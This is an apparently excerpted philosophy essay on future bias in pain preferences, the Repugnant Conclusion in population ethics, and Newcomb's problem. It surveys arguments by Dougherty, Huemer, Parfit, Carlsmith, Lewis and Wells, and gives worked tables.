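Dougherty describes a patient whose future bias affects what she does. Without such a case, the bias might seem harmless even if it is irrational, because nobody can move a pain into the past. The example works only for people who are also averse to risk, meaning that they will always accept a slightly worse average result to bring the good and bad outcomes closer together. People who buy fire insurance do something similar, since they know that the company expects to profit.

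On Monday the patient learns that she has an equal chance of having either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. After any operation she will forget whether she has had it, but she can always see a calendar.

On Monday a doctor offers her a pill. If she is on the early course, it will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes, and if she is on the late course, it will lengthen it by 31. The pill adds a minute to her expected pain but halves the gap between the outcomes, so she takes it. On Wednesday she wakes up not knowing whether she had surgery the day before, and the doctor offers a second pill that adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain on the early course and removes 30 on the late course.

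| Minutes of pain | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead on Monday, no pill | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Ahead on Monday, with the first pill | 271 | 211 | 60 |
| Ahead on Wednesday, after the first pill | 31 | 211 | 180 |
| Ahead on Wednesday, with both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 |
| Whole week, with both pills | 301 | 181 | 120 |

On Wednesday she considers only the pain ahead of her. The second pill adds no pain on average and narrows the gap in future pain between the two courses, so she takes that too. Whichever course she is on, she ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills. A patient who gave past pain its full weight would compare totals of 271 and 211 minutes and refuse the second pill because it would widen that gap.

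The bias can be partial. Suppose she gives each minute of past pain a fraction $w$ of the weight of a future minute. On Wednesday the early course counts as $240w + 31$ minutes, so the gap is $|180 - 240w|$ before the second pill and $|120 - 240w|$ after it. The pill narrows the gap whenever $w$ is less than 0.625. With different operation times, it would also narrow the gap for people with a weaker bias.

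Telling her the whole plan in advance does not help. On Monday, taking the first pill serves her preferences better whether or not she will take the second, and on Wednesday the same is true of the second pill. Dougherty notes that her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated.

One of the four responses Dougherty considers is to deny that accepting the loss is irrational. A patient who could bind herself on Monday would avoid the loss, much as a resolute chooser escapes the dealer who exploits Savage's lunchtime preferences. Or perhaps rationality requires only that her preferences fit together at each moment. After all, people often become more conservative as they get older without being irrational. Dougherty answers that these people give up their earlier politics, while a future-biased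 patient approves of both sets of preferences on both Monday and Wednesday. He concedes that if her Monday and Wednesday selves were different agents, they would have no duty to agree. Someone who no longer believes in a deep, lasting self might find it easier to accept that they are different agents.

The other responses are that it is irrational to be risk-averse, to be future-biased, or to combine the two. Dougherty tentatively blames future bias, though he doubts that anyone could feel indifferent between a root canal a minute from now and one just finished. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) rightly questions the inference from an irrational combination of preferences to an irrational preference within it. As with the Allais gambles, an agent cannot work out from the conflict alone which preference to give up, and someone may care more about having pain behind them than about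 insuring against risk.

In a later paper, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty no longer appeals to a guaranteed loss. He argues that an agent should trade pain against goods at a fixed rate, whether the pain is past or future. Suppose a patient thinks on Monday that a week's holiday would not be worth an hour of pain. If she wakes up on Wednesday hoping that she has already had the pain and earned the holiday, she has changed the rate only because time has passed. A defender of future bias will answer that relief consists in exactly this change. Phillips argues in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* that, on the usual conception of future bias, such preferences are not open to rational assessment at all, which would make both sides mistaken.

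### How common the bias is

Some critics of future bias thought that people are biased about their own pains and pleasures but neutral about other people's, and took this difference to suggest that the bias comes from emotion and not from reasoning. An experiment by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) seemed to support them. Participants asked for 60% more compensation for five boring hours of data entry in the future than for the same work in the past, but recommended the same pay for a stranger in either case.

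In *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) tested the claim with unequal amounts, as in Parfit's hospital. They recruited 522 Americans online and excluded 220 who left questions unanswered or failed an attention check. The remaining 302 imagined an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage who has forgotten whether the ship's food dispenser served a certain meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or will serve it once, tomorrow. Depending on the version, the meal was the astronaut's favourite or most disliked, and the astronaut was the participant or a man called Freddie.

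| Meals | Future-biased answer | Opposite answer | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own disliked meals | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meals | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Own favourite meals | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favourite meals | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

Most people preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future, as Parfit would have predicted, but they had the same preference for Freddie. This removes the critics' evidence that people are neutral about whether others' bad experiences are past or future, at least for cases like these. Wheeler's University of Chicago dissertation also reports that people prefer pain to be past, for themselves and for others, and will accept extra past pain to avoid future pain.

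The result was reversed for favourite meals. Most people preferred ten past meals to one future meal, so they give past pleasures some weight. Greene and colleagues suggest that critics could build a new argument on this difference, since it is not obvious why the past should matter less for pains than for pleasures. They also cite an earlier experiment with electric shocks, in which people were less future-biased when they believed they could affect the past. This fits the idea that the bias is related to what people can still change.

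If the participants simply added up the meals, those who chose ten past bad meals gave each one less than a tenth of the weight of a future one. Anyone who treated surgical pain the same way and was averse to risk would take both of Dougherty's pills. But a bad meal is much milder than surgical pain, and the researchers had to discard 42% of their sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what patients would want.

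Future bias is common, but that does not make it rational. Still, it is a problem for anyone who condemns the man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays because he seems obviously mistaken, but dismisses the equally strong impression that the patient in Parfit's hospital is not mistaken. A critic of both can say that the timing of a pain never matters, but most people are surer that it is reasonable to feel relieved when a pain is over than they are of that principle. If the indifferent man is mistaken, a more plausible explanation is that whether a pain falls on a Tuesday has no bearing on how much it should matter. Philosophers still dispute whether a pain's being in the past does.

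One benefit of giving up future bias, Parfit pointed out, is that a dying person who was neutral about time would not be greatly troubled by having nothing to look forward to, because she would have her whole life to look back on. The answers about favourite meals suggest that many people could already take some comfort in looking back.

The patient in Parfit's hospital loses nothing by hoping that his ten hours of pain are behind him, because the hope doesn't affect what he does. The patient with the pills does have a decision to make, and she can make it for the whole week on Monday, when all the pain is still ahead and she is not yet biased against any of it. If she takes the first pill, she should ask the doctor not to offer her the second.

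## The Repugnant Conclusion: refusing a conclusion without saying which premise is false

Savage gave up a preference because he accepted the principle it violated. Someone else might keep her preference, agree that it conflicts with principles she finds convincing, and decline to say which principle is false. Some people respond this way to an argument in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in both size and how well their members live. Parfit presented the argument in *Reasons and Persons* and disliked its conclusion so much that he named it the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

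### From ten people to ten thousand

Suppose a number can measure how well someone's life goes. Lives above zero are worth living, lives below zero are worse than no life at all, and a life at 1 is barely worth living.

In one population, ten people each have a welfare level of 100. In a second, the same ten people are at 101 and ninety more people exist, each at 1. The second seems better than the first, because the original ten gain and the other ninety have lives worth living. In a third, the same hundred people are all at 12. Compared with the second, the original ten lose 89 points each, but the other ninety gain 11 each. Total welfare rises from 1,100 to 1,200, the average rises from 11 to 12, and everyone is equal, so the third seems better than the second. It follows that a hundred people at 12 are better than ten people at 100.

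Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, bases this reasoning on three principles:

- **Benign addition:** making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, gives a better population.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two populations contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
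- **Transitivity:** a population that is better than a second one, which is itself better than a third, is also better than the third.

All three compare populations only by their members' welfare, leaving aside justice, freedom and knowledge. In the best-known form of Parfit's argument, the first step adds new people without changing the lives of the original people. Huemer's version of the step also makes them better off, so it is harder to resist.

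Nothing in the principles says to stop at 12. The same two steps work again from there.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 at 101 and 90 at 1 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 100 at 12 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 100 at 13 and 900 at 1 | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 at 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 at 2.4 and 9,000 at 0.1 | 3,300 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 at 0.34 | 3,400 | 0.34 |

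Suppose a round begins with everyone at $w$, raises them by a small amount $\delta$, and adds nine times as many people at a small positive level $\varepsilon$. The average is then

$$\frac{w + \delta + 9\varepsilon}{10}$$

and the second step puts everyone slightly above it. Since $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, repeated rounds bring the level as close to zero as we like, and the principles rank each population above the one before. Adding a vast number of people at the start gives the same result in one round. Philosophers usually present it that way, with a happy population A, an enlarged population A+ and a levelled population Z.

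### What it costs to deny each principle

Someone who denies benign addition has to say that A+ is no better than A, although the original people are better off and the new ones are glad to be alive. She might say this because she ranks populations by average welfare, which falls from 100 to 11 in the first step. But suppose she must add either one person at −10 or ninety people at 1 to the original ten. The first option lowers the average to 90 and the second lowers it to 10.9, so on her view it is better to create the one person whose life is worse than nothing. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Her view also makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they count towards the average.

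She might say instead that a life makes the world better only if it is above some critical level, such as 10, and makes it worse if it is below. The ninety people at 1 then count as −9 each, which is enough to make A+ worse than A. But on this view, a world of a million people in torment at −100 counts for −110 million, and a world of thirteen million people with lives just worth living, at 1, counts for −117 million. The second world is worse, even though everyone in it has reason to be glad to exist.

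Parfit preferred to deny non-anti-egalitarianism. He suggested that a change is for the worse if it loses one of the best things in life, even if it brings great net benefits. If only the ten people at 101 have music as good as Mozart's, then levelling everyone to 12 loses something that no number of small gains can replace. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, and that a series of similarly small steps leads down through other composers. Parfit has to say that no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart, while granting that Mozart is only slightly better. His view also implies that letting a few people hear Mozart might matter more than food and medicine for millions, and Parfit himself sometimes found the view crazy.

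A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny transitivity, so they can accept both steps and still rank A above Z. Huemer's best argument against them works with any circle of four things. Suppose apples are better than oranges, oranges than pears, pears than grapes, and grapes than apples. One bag contains an apple and a pear, and another contains an orange and some grapes. The apple is better than the orange and the pear is better than the grapes, so the first bag seems better. But the orange is better than the pear and the grapes are better than the apple, so the second bag seems better. To avoid the contradiction, Temkin and Rachels would have to say that a combination can fail to be better even when each of its parts is better and the parts do not affect one another.

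### "I will just not do that"

In August 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that includes a version of this argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* compares dealing with moral philosophers to being mugged. In its example, a philosopher demands Alexander's wallet, and when he refuses, she gets him to agree that drowning kittens is worse than petting them. She then gives a proof, in which he can find no flaw, that anyone who believes this and keeps his wallet must allocate all the value in the world to geese.

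Alexander's own principle is that it is bad to create people with lives below zero, and neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. But he expects that a clever philosopher could derive something horrible from this too, such as that seagulls should peck out his eyes. If so, he writes, "I will just not do that", and he will switch to other axioms. If every set of axioms leads somewhere terrible when extended to infinity, he will refuse to extend them that far. Meanwhile he will stay in world A, with its five billion extremely happy people.

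Alexander softened his position in a follow-up post, which Carlsmith quotes in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*. He admits that he was doing philosophy "just like everyone else" and describes himself as more or less a moral non-realist who plays at realism because it makes his intuitions more coherent. He would stop if his system required him to torture as many people as possible, and he thinks the Repugnant Conclusion calls for the same response. He prefers to leave this part of ethics vague until someone finds rules that fit his intuitions better. He also revises his principle so that morality forbids creating people with lives below zero but has no rule about creating happy ones.

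The revised principle does not block the argument. If creating happy people is neutral, then the first step combines a benefit to the existing people with something neutral, and it is hard to see why that wouldn't be an improvement. The follow-up on Astral Codex Ten also contains the complaint that hurting actual people to please potential ones is repugnant, however good or bad the resulting lives are. But the first step hurts nobody. The second hurts the original people, but by then the added people exist too, so it takes from some actual people to help other actual people. The complaint explains why someone might dislike Z when she compares it directly with A, but it doesn't identify which step she should reject.

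Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may not need to know which premise is false. Huemer, who accepts the conclusion, grants that a person can sometimes know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. People knew that things move long before anyone had a good answer to Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Alexander can likewise give a Moorean reply, that A is better than Z and so at least one of the three principles is false. This reply is consistent, but he then has to be less confident in the principles wherever they are used. If he spreads his doubt across all three, he should trust each somewhat less even when it supports a conclusion he likes.

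It might have been easier not to hear the argument at all. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow (2021) argue that an ordinary person who could learn whether moral nihilism is true, without giving anything up, would probably do better not to. They compare her to someone who loves films with a surprising twist and so has good reason not to hear the plot beforehand. Even if they are right, their point is about whether to investigate, so it doesn't help someone who has already heard the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

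### What the refusal protects

Carlsmith thinks Alexander has an important point, because if moral anti-realism is true, nobody has to replace a happy world with Z, which Carlsmith pictures as an enormous farm of barely contented lizards. Someone who refuses is often trying not to give up something she loves under pressure from philosophy, especially philosophy she doesn't really believe but feels she should. Carlsmith's realist friends feel this pressure too. They accept the Repugnant Conclusion because they think it is true, but they say they would choose utopia over the lizards if they were free to do what they liked.

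But keeping world A is only one choice, and population ethics has to compare many other worlds. Carlsmith points out that Alexander does not say what he would do if no set of rules could satisfy all his intuitions, even though there are proofs that none can. Carlsmith's second essay, *Seeing More Whole*, develops the point with an imaginary interview. On Monday someone says that she prefers A+ to A, on Tuesday Z to A+, and on Wednesday utopia to any number of lizards. On Thursday she says that her preferences never form a circle. Each answer sounds sensible, but nobody could have all four attitudes, so if she later tells people worried about future generations to adopt her policy instead, there will be no such policy for them to adopt.

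The interview might suggest that she should revise her views because she values consistency. Carlsmith quotes the writer Nate Soares, who says he is built to care about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith doubts that such a taste can explain why arguments have authority over people who don't believe in moral truth. If consistency were one value among others, a person could weigh it against the rest and decide that she didn't care about it much. But someone who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it doesn't need a taste for consistency to see that she has a problem, because she cannot do both, whatever she values.

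Transitivity is different, because a person really can prefer A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z. Elliott and Isserow follow Hume in placing almost no limits on what a rational agent may want, but they do require her preferences to be transitive. An anti-realist could ask why she should accept that requirement. If her only reason is that she likes orderly preferences, Carlsmith doubts that this could outweigh her love of utopia or her horror of the lizard farm. He finds the threat of a money pump not much more persuasive, since the sums at stake are small and she really has each preference in the circle. To make those preferences transitive, she would have to give up something she cares about.

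### What Carlsmith offers instead

Carlsmith himself answers that someone who refuses to systematise does not know what she is doing with her life. He thinks philosophy can help a person learn which combinations of attitudes are possible, see which attitudes her choices in fact express, and decide whether she wants to go on being that kind of person.

For the first job, he describes asking the parts of himself that care about each principle to look at A, A+ and Z together and accept that they can't all get what they want, without trying to decide at once which principle to drop. He became sadder and calmer about the problem, and none of the principles seemed obvious any more. He now likes non-anti-egalitarianism less than he did.

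Carlsmith's example of the second and third jobs is a man who is eating pork when a friend tells him about someone who keeps a dog in a metal crate too small for it to roll over in. The man is horrified. Then he remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way, and finds that he doesn't mind. He looks for a pattern in his reactions and discovers that he cares about whichever animals his culture has taught him to care about. He has learned something about himself, but that doesn't settle what he should do. He can go on eating pork, knowing what he is supporting. Or he can think again about the dog, conclude that he was reacting to its suffering, and stop eating pork because pigs suffer too, even if he never feels the same pity for them. Carlsmith thinks the choice would partly determine what the man cares about.

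This explains better than a taste for consistency does why an anti-realist might keep listening to arguments. It also explains why "whatever seems reasonable in each case" is an unsatisfying policy, since a person who follows it can't say what her choices add up to. But Carlsmith admits that self-knowledge is one good among many and competes for time with jogging and public speaking. He gives no argument that someone is mistaken if she follows his advice, understands that her preferences are circular, and decides she would rather keep them all than give any up.

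### Whether a slaveholder could have refused in the same way

Carlsmith notices that a slaveholder could have said what Alexander says. An abolitionist might show that the slaveholder's own principles about freedom also apply to the people he owns. The slaveholder finds no flaw in the argument, but he is sure that he is entitled to keep them, so he replies that he just won't free them. If it is always legitimate to refuse a conclusion in this way, then his refusal is legitimate too.

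The objection is decisive against a policy of refusing whenever an argument becomes unwelcome, because that policy protects whatever judgements a person starts with. It is weaker against Alexander's refusal. The slaveholder profits from his refusal and real people are harmed by it, whereas Alexander gains nothing by ranking A above Z, and the people in Z don't exist to object. Self-interest is known to distort judgement, so a person should trust her reluctance less if accepting the argument would be against her interests. Alexander's ranking is therefore less suspect than a general unwillingness to consider future people, because helping them might be expensive.

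Consistency alone does not require a slaveholder to free his slaves. Carlsmith describes a man who signs a declaration that all men are equal and owns slaves. A philosopher can show him that he does not live by the declaration, but he can restore consistency by withdrawing it. A slaveholder who never believed in equality doesn't have this inconsistency in the first place. Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists have more trouble than realists in explaining what is wrong with such a man. They can condemn him by their own values and hope that he would change if he looked properly at what he was doing, but they cannot say that he has missed a fact about what is right.

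### Whether anti-realists should want a system at all

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao argues that anti-realists may have no good reason to revise many of their judgements for the sake of a better theory. His argument concerns only those who deny that there are moral truths in any substantial sense, because he counts as realists even people who think moral truths depend on human attitudes.

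A realist can prefer simple theories because they are more likely to be true. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, and each might be wrong or permissible. If ten unrelated duties determine which are wrong, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible patterns. If one underlying feature determines it, and there are ten candidates for that feature, there are only ten possible patterns. Suppose also that the actual pattern fits both theories, and that the patterns possible under each theory are equally likely. The actual pattern is then about a hundred times more probable under the unified theory. A realist who also thinks her judgements about cases are often wrong can therefore have good reason to give up some of them for a simpler theory.

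An anti-realist cannot use this reasoning, because she thinks there is no moral truth for simplicity to be evidence of. Zhao considers three other reasons she might give for preferring a simple theory. One is that it is easier to use, but people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, whereas a simple theory can require them to calculate all the consequences of an act, which is very hard.

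She might say that it is unfair to rely on a distinction that no deeper principle explains. Shelly Kagan, whose view Zhao discusses, gives the example of a slaveholder who finds that a rule based on skin colour matches his judgements about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, though this match does not justify the rule. But most people think that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, and they would not give up that belief just because they could not derive it from something else. Kagan admits that justifications have to stop somewhere.

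Or she might like unified theories. Zhao thinks it would be presumptuous to condemn other people based on a taste they do not share. He concludes that anti-realists can still resolve local conflicts, but that moral philosophy may otherwise have to leave things roughly as they are.

Zhao's argument gives Alexander less freedom than it seems to. People can be troubled by the Repugnant Conclusion without valuing simplicity, because each of the three principles is appealing on its own. If Alexander finds all of them convincing and also ranks A above Z, his judgements conflict whether or not he wants a theory. The argument does allow him to resolve the conflict untidily. He could keep non-anti-egalitarianism for ordinary cases and add that it fails when levelling would bring the best lives below some threshold. A realist might object that this exception is too arbitrary to be true. An anti-realist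 can reply that it describes what he wants, and that he meant something like this when he refused to extend things to infinity.

He would still have to say roughly where the threshold is. The table above goes from 100 to 12, 2.3 and then 0.34, and he must find a row where the change makes things worse even though it gives the same people a higher total, a higher average and more equality.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

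Huemer thinks we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He is a realist who treats moral intuitions as fallible evidence. He thinks an intuition is a better candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, if a plausible bias would explain it, if several independent arguments count against it, if nothing else supports it, and if there is a natural explanation of why the opposite would be true. He argues that the judgement that A is better than Z meets all five conditions. The natural explanation is that total welfare determines how good a population is.

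He gives four main reasons to think that bias produces the judgement. People may imagine living in each world and prefer A because they would be happier there, although this ignores the extra people who get to live in Z. They cannot picture large numbers, so a billion years of some pleasure hardly appeals to them more than a million years of it. They also underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if someone could fold it in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. And they are bad at judging lives with welfare close to zero, so they may think they are imagining a life at 2 when they are really imagining one at −1.

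These biases are real, but it is less clear how much of the judgement they explain. We can test the point about large numbers on the first round of the table. Anyone can picture ten people or a hundred, so if someone still thinks that ten at 100 are better than a hundred at 12, difficulty with large numbers is not her reason. Huemer can reply that many people do not mind this step and recoil only when the numbers become enormous. He reports a similar shift with pleasures. Fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, but one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

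Carlsmith mentions a version of the argument that can test the first bias. One person chooses between a wonderful human life and an extremely long life as a slightly happy lizard. In this case, it is not a mistake to ask which life she would prefer. Many people would probably still choose the human life, which suggests that their dislike of Z does not come only from imagining themselves in it. However, the lizard's life is so long that they may be underestimating it.

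### When a suspect origin counts against a judgement

An argument from bias can remove a reason for believing something without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, gives the example of someone who thinks that incest is wrong and learns that evolution or her upbringing produced this belief. She now has less reason to trust it, but nothing she learned suggests that incest is permissible. In the same way, if our poor grasp of large numbers explains why A seems better than Z, we should stop relying on that impression, but we still need a separate reason to believe that Z is better. Huemer has other arguments that it is, but the one set out above rests on the three principles, so it matters whether those principles also have suspect origins.

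Sharon Street, who defended the man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, thinks the problem spreads to all our values. If illegitimate influences contaminated all the judgements that human reflection began with, then testing some of them against others means checking contaminated judgements against contaminated judgements. Huemer replies with an example in which six witnesses saw a getaway car. Two of them give the same licence number, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective can be fairly sure that the two who agree are right, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance.

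The agreement between these premises is strong evidence only if they appeal to us for independent reasons. Benign addition and non-anti-egalitarianism may both appeal to us because we are used to adding up gains and losses, which works well in household budgets and hospital planning. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the dispute is partly about whether gains and losses to different people add up in this way.

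Huemer also thinks that bias affects abstract principles less than judgements about cases, because evolution and culture have given people strong feelings about incest and babies but few about the structure of value. He trusts formal principles such as transitivity most. But he admits that people accept generalisations after thinking of typical examples and overlook the unusual ones. This could affect the first two principles. Someone who finds benign addition obvious is probably picturing a few extra people with decent lives, not billions with lives just above zero. If we cannot trust her reaction to the billions when she looks at Z, we cannot assume that she considered them when she accepted the principle.

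The argument from large numbers weakens the case against Z and, to some extent, the case for it. It is a bigger problem for opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion who, like Alexander, rely mainly on how bad Z seems than for those who, like Parfit, give a reason for objecting to the step from A+ to Z. Parfit's reason is that the best things in life would be lost. That loss is easy to picture, but someone who thinks no number of small gains could make up for it may still be underestimating how small gains add up.

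A realist can call the cause of a judgement suspect if it would have produced the judgement whether or not the judgement was true. Anti-realists need a different test, but Carlsmith points out that they often talk the same way as realists without having justified it. The man who pities dogs and not pigs has learned that his culture caused the difference, but something caused all his other values too. If he still feels the difference after learning where it came from, its origin alone does not make it a mistake.

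This objection doesn't defeat the argument from large numbers, because that argument concerns a mistake about the facts. Someone who reacts to a billion lives as she would to a million has misjudged what she is comparing, much as Parfit's readers may have misjudged what survival involves. Even Hume could criticise her preference on that ground. If she corrected for the mistake as well as she could and still preferred A, an anti-realist would have no further objection.

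### Which judgement people give up

In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists. They agreed that a theory of population ethics is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They did not claim that the conclusion is true, and their reasons for signing differed. Alexander could therefore accept the statement and still reject Z, but he could not then dismiss a theory merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

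*Concrete Over Abstract*, by Philipp Schoenegger and Ben Grodeck, reports an online experiment in which people without philosophical training endorsed general principles about populations and also judged particular cases. When the two conflicted, participants could revise either one or leave the conflict alone, and they were more likely to revise the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did the reverse with gambles, changing their choices more often than they dropped their rules. People may hold on to moral judgements more firmly than to choices between lotteries, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. Huemer would add that judgements about cases are the most open to bias, so people's reluctance to revise them does not show that the judgements are right.

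Alexander doesn't have to choose between A and Z, so he can leave the question open for a long time. But people have to decide whether to have children and how much to spend on protecting future generations, and arguments about those decisions often rely on principles like benign addition. If he wants to reject such an argument because of what its principles imply, he should first decide which of them to give up, or at least trust all of them less when they support something he already wanted to do.

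## Newcomb's problem: when the argued choice leaves the agent poorer

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about choice that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Everyone in the debate wants more money, so unlike the Repugnant Conclusion, the problem involves no dispute about what is worth having. There are good arguments for two opposite ways of getting the money.

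An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is very rarely wrong predicted her choice. He put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, and she can't change what he did.

| | He expected one box | He expected both |
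|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways to count the same money

The argument for taking both boxes is that she gets $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Taking both therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it has a better result in every possible state of the world.

Dominance is a poor guide when a choice affects which state comes about. *Decision Theory FAQ*, which crazy88 co-wrote for the LessWrong forum, gives the example of stealing a coat. Whether or not the thief is charged, he is better off with the coat than without it. But stealing makes charges much more likely, so this is not a good argument for theft. Two-boxers, who take both boxes, accept this but point out that the theft causes the charges, whereas nothing the agent does today can cause yesterday's prediction.

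The argument for taking one box treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever choice he predicts. The expected values are then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever he is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

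These arguments belong to two general theories, which Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* states in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let $A$ be an option, each $K_i$ a situation the agent might be in but can't control, and $u$ the value of the result.

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(K_i \mid A)\,u(A, K_i) \qquad\qquad U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\,u(A, K_i)$$

In evidential decision theory, the agent maximises $V$, which uses the probability of each situation given that she chooses $A$. In causal decision theory, she maximises $U$, which uses the same probabilities for every option because her choice has no effect on which situation she is in. If she assigns probability $q$ to the million being in the box, $U$ is $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ for taking one box and 1,000 more for taking both, whatever $q$ is.

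Neither theory requires the agent to want anything new. But nearly everyone who follows the causal argument leaves with $1,000, and nearly everyone who ignores it leaves with $1 million, so the argument seems to conflict with what she wants. Two-boxers deny this because they think taking both boxes best serves her wish for money.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% favoured taking both boxes, about 31% favoured taking one, and the rest gave neither answer. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford think the disagreement arises because the story leaves out details that people fill in differently. This may explain some of the disagreement, but philosophers who agree that the predictor used a brain scan the day before still disagree about how many boxes to take.

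Someone who can't decide between the theories could compare what is at stake on each. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, taking one box is better by $799,000 on the evidential calculation, and taking both is better by $1,000 on the causal one. If she weights these amounts by her confidence in each theory, she should take one box unless her confidence in evidential decision theory is below 1 in 800. But this treats a dollar of $V$ as equal to a dollar of $U$, and a convinced two-boxer thinks that taking one box could not gain her any of the $799,000.

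### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that he never had the chance to be rich. By the time he chose, there was no million in the box, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued that if someone can predict irrational choices and rewards them, irrational people will do well.

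Wells illustrates the reply with a version in which the predictor looks only at eye color and puts the million in the box for anyone with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eye color, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

This shows that the richer group need not have chosen better. However, an agent normally knows her own eye colour, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, and evidential decision theorists would take both boxes too. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know what the predictor saw until she knows what she will choose. A one-boxer can therefore accept everything Wells says about eyes and still take one box from the predictor.

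Lewis wanted to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor can make rational people poor. He imagined a predictor who promises a million to anyone who makes the irrational choice by the standards of evidential decision theory. But if the agent believes the promise, that choice has the higher expected value and is therefore rational by those standards, so the story contradicts itself. Two-boxers can be sure, when they choose, that the choice they consider irrational is the one that pays, but one-boxers never can. Lewis concluded with regret that the debate was a standoff.

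The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the standoff in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's paper. He imagines a host who offers causal decision theorists a five-star menu and evidential decision theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this doesn't show that their theory is better, because the guests had different options. A comparison is fair only between people who face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Two-boxers compare people whose closed boxes have the same contents, and find that two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. One-boxers compare people who have the same information when they choose, and find that one-boxers are far ahead. Schwarz, himself a two-boxer, concludes that anyone who argues from the winnings has already assumed the theory they are defending.

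### A case with equal opportunities

Wells tries to avoid this difficulty with a case in which a fair coin determines what is in the box. The box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and a bill for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless because it does not change the contents.

Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it free, and off if it contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

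Suppose the predictor is always right. An evidential reasoner then expects the following results, leaving aside the fee:

| | After seeing the light on | After seeing the light off | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Takes it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Once she has looked, paying seems better to her whatever she sees, even though taking the box free is better by $3,000 on average. This can happen because the light is on for three in four people who take the box free, but for only one in four who pay.

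Eva, Wells's evidential reasoner, knows that she will pay $3,000 for the box if she looks at the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. Casey, a causal reasoner, knows that paying cannot improve what is in the box, so she takes it for free whatever the light shows and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both women the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because she chooses badly.

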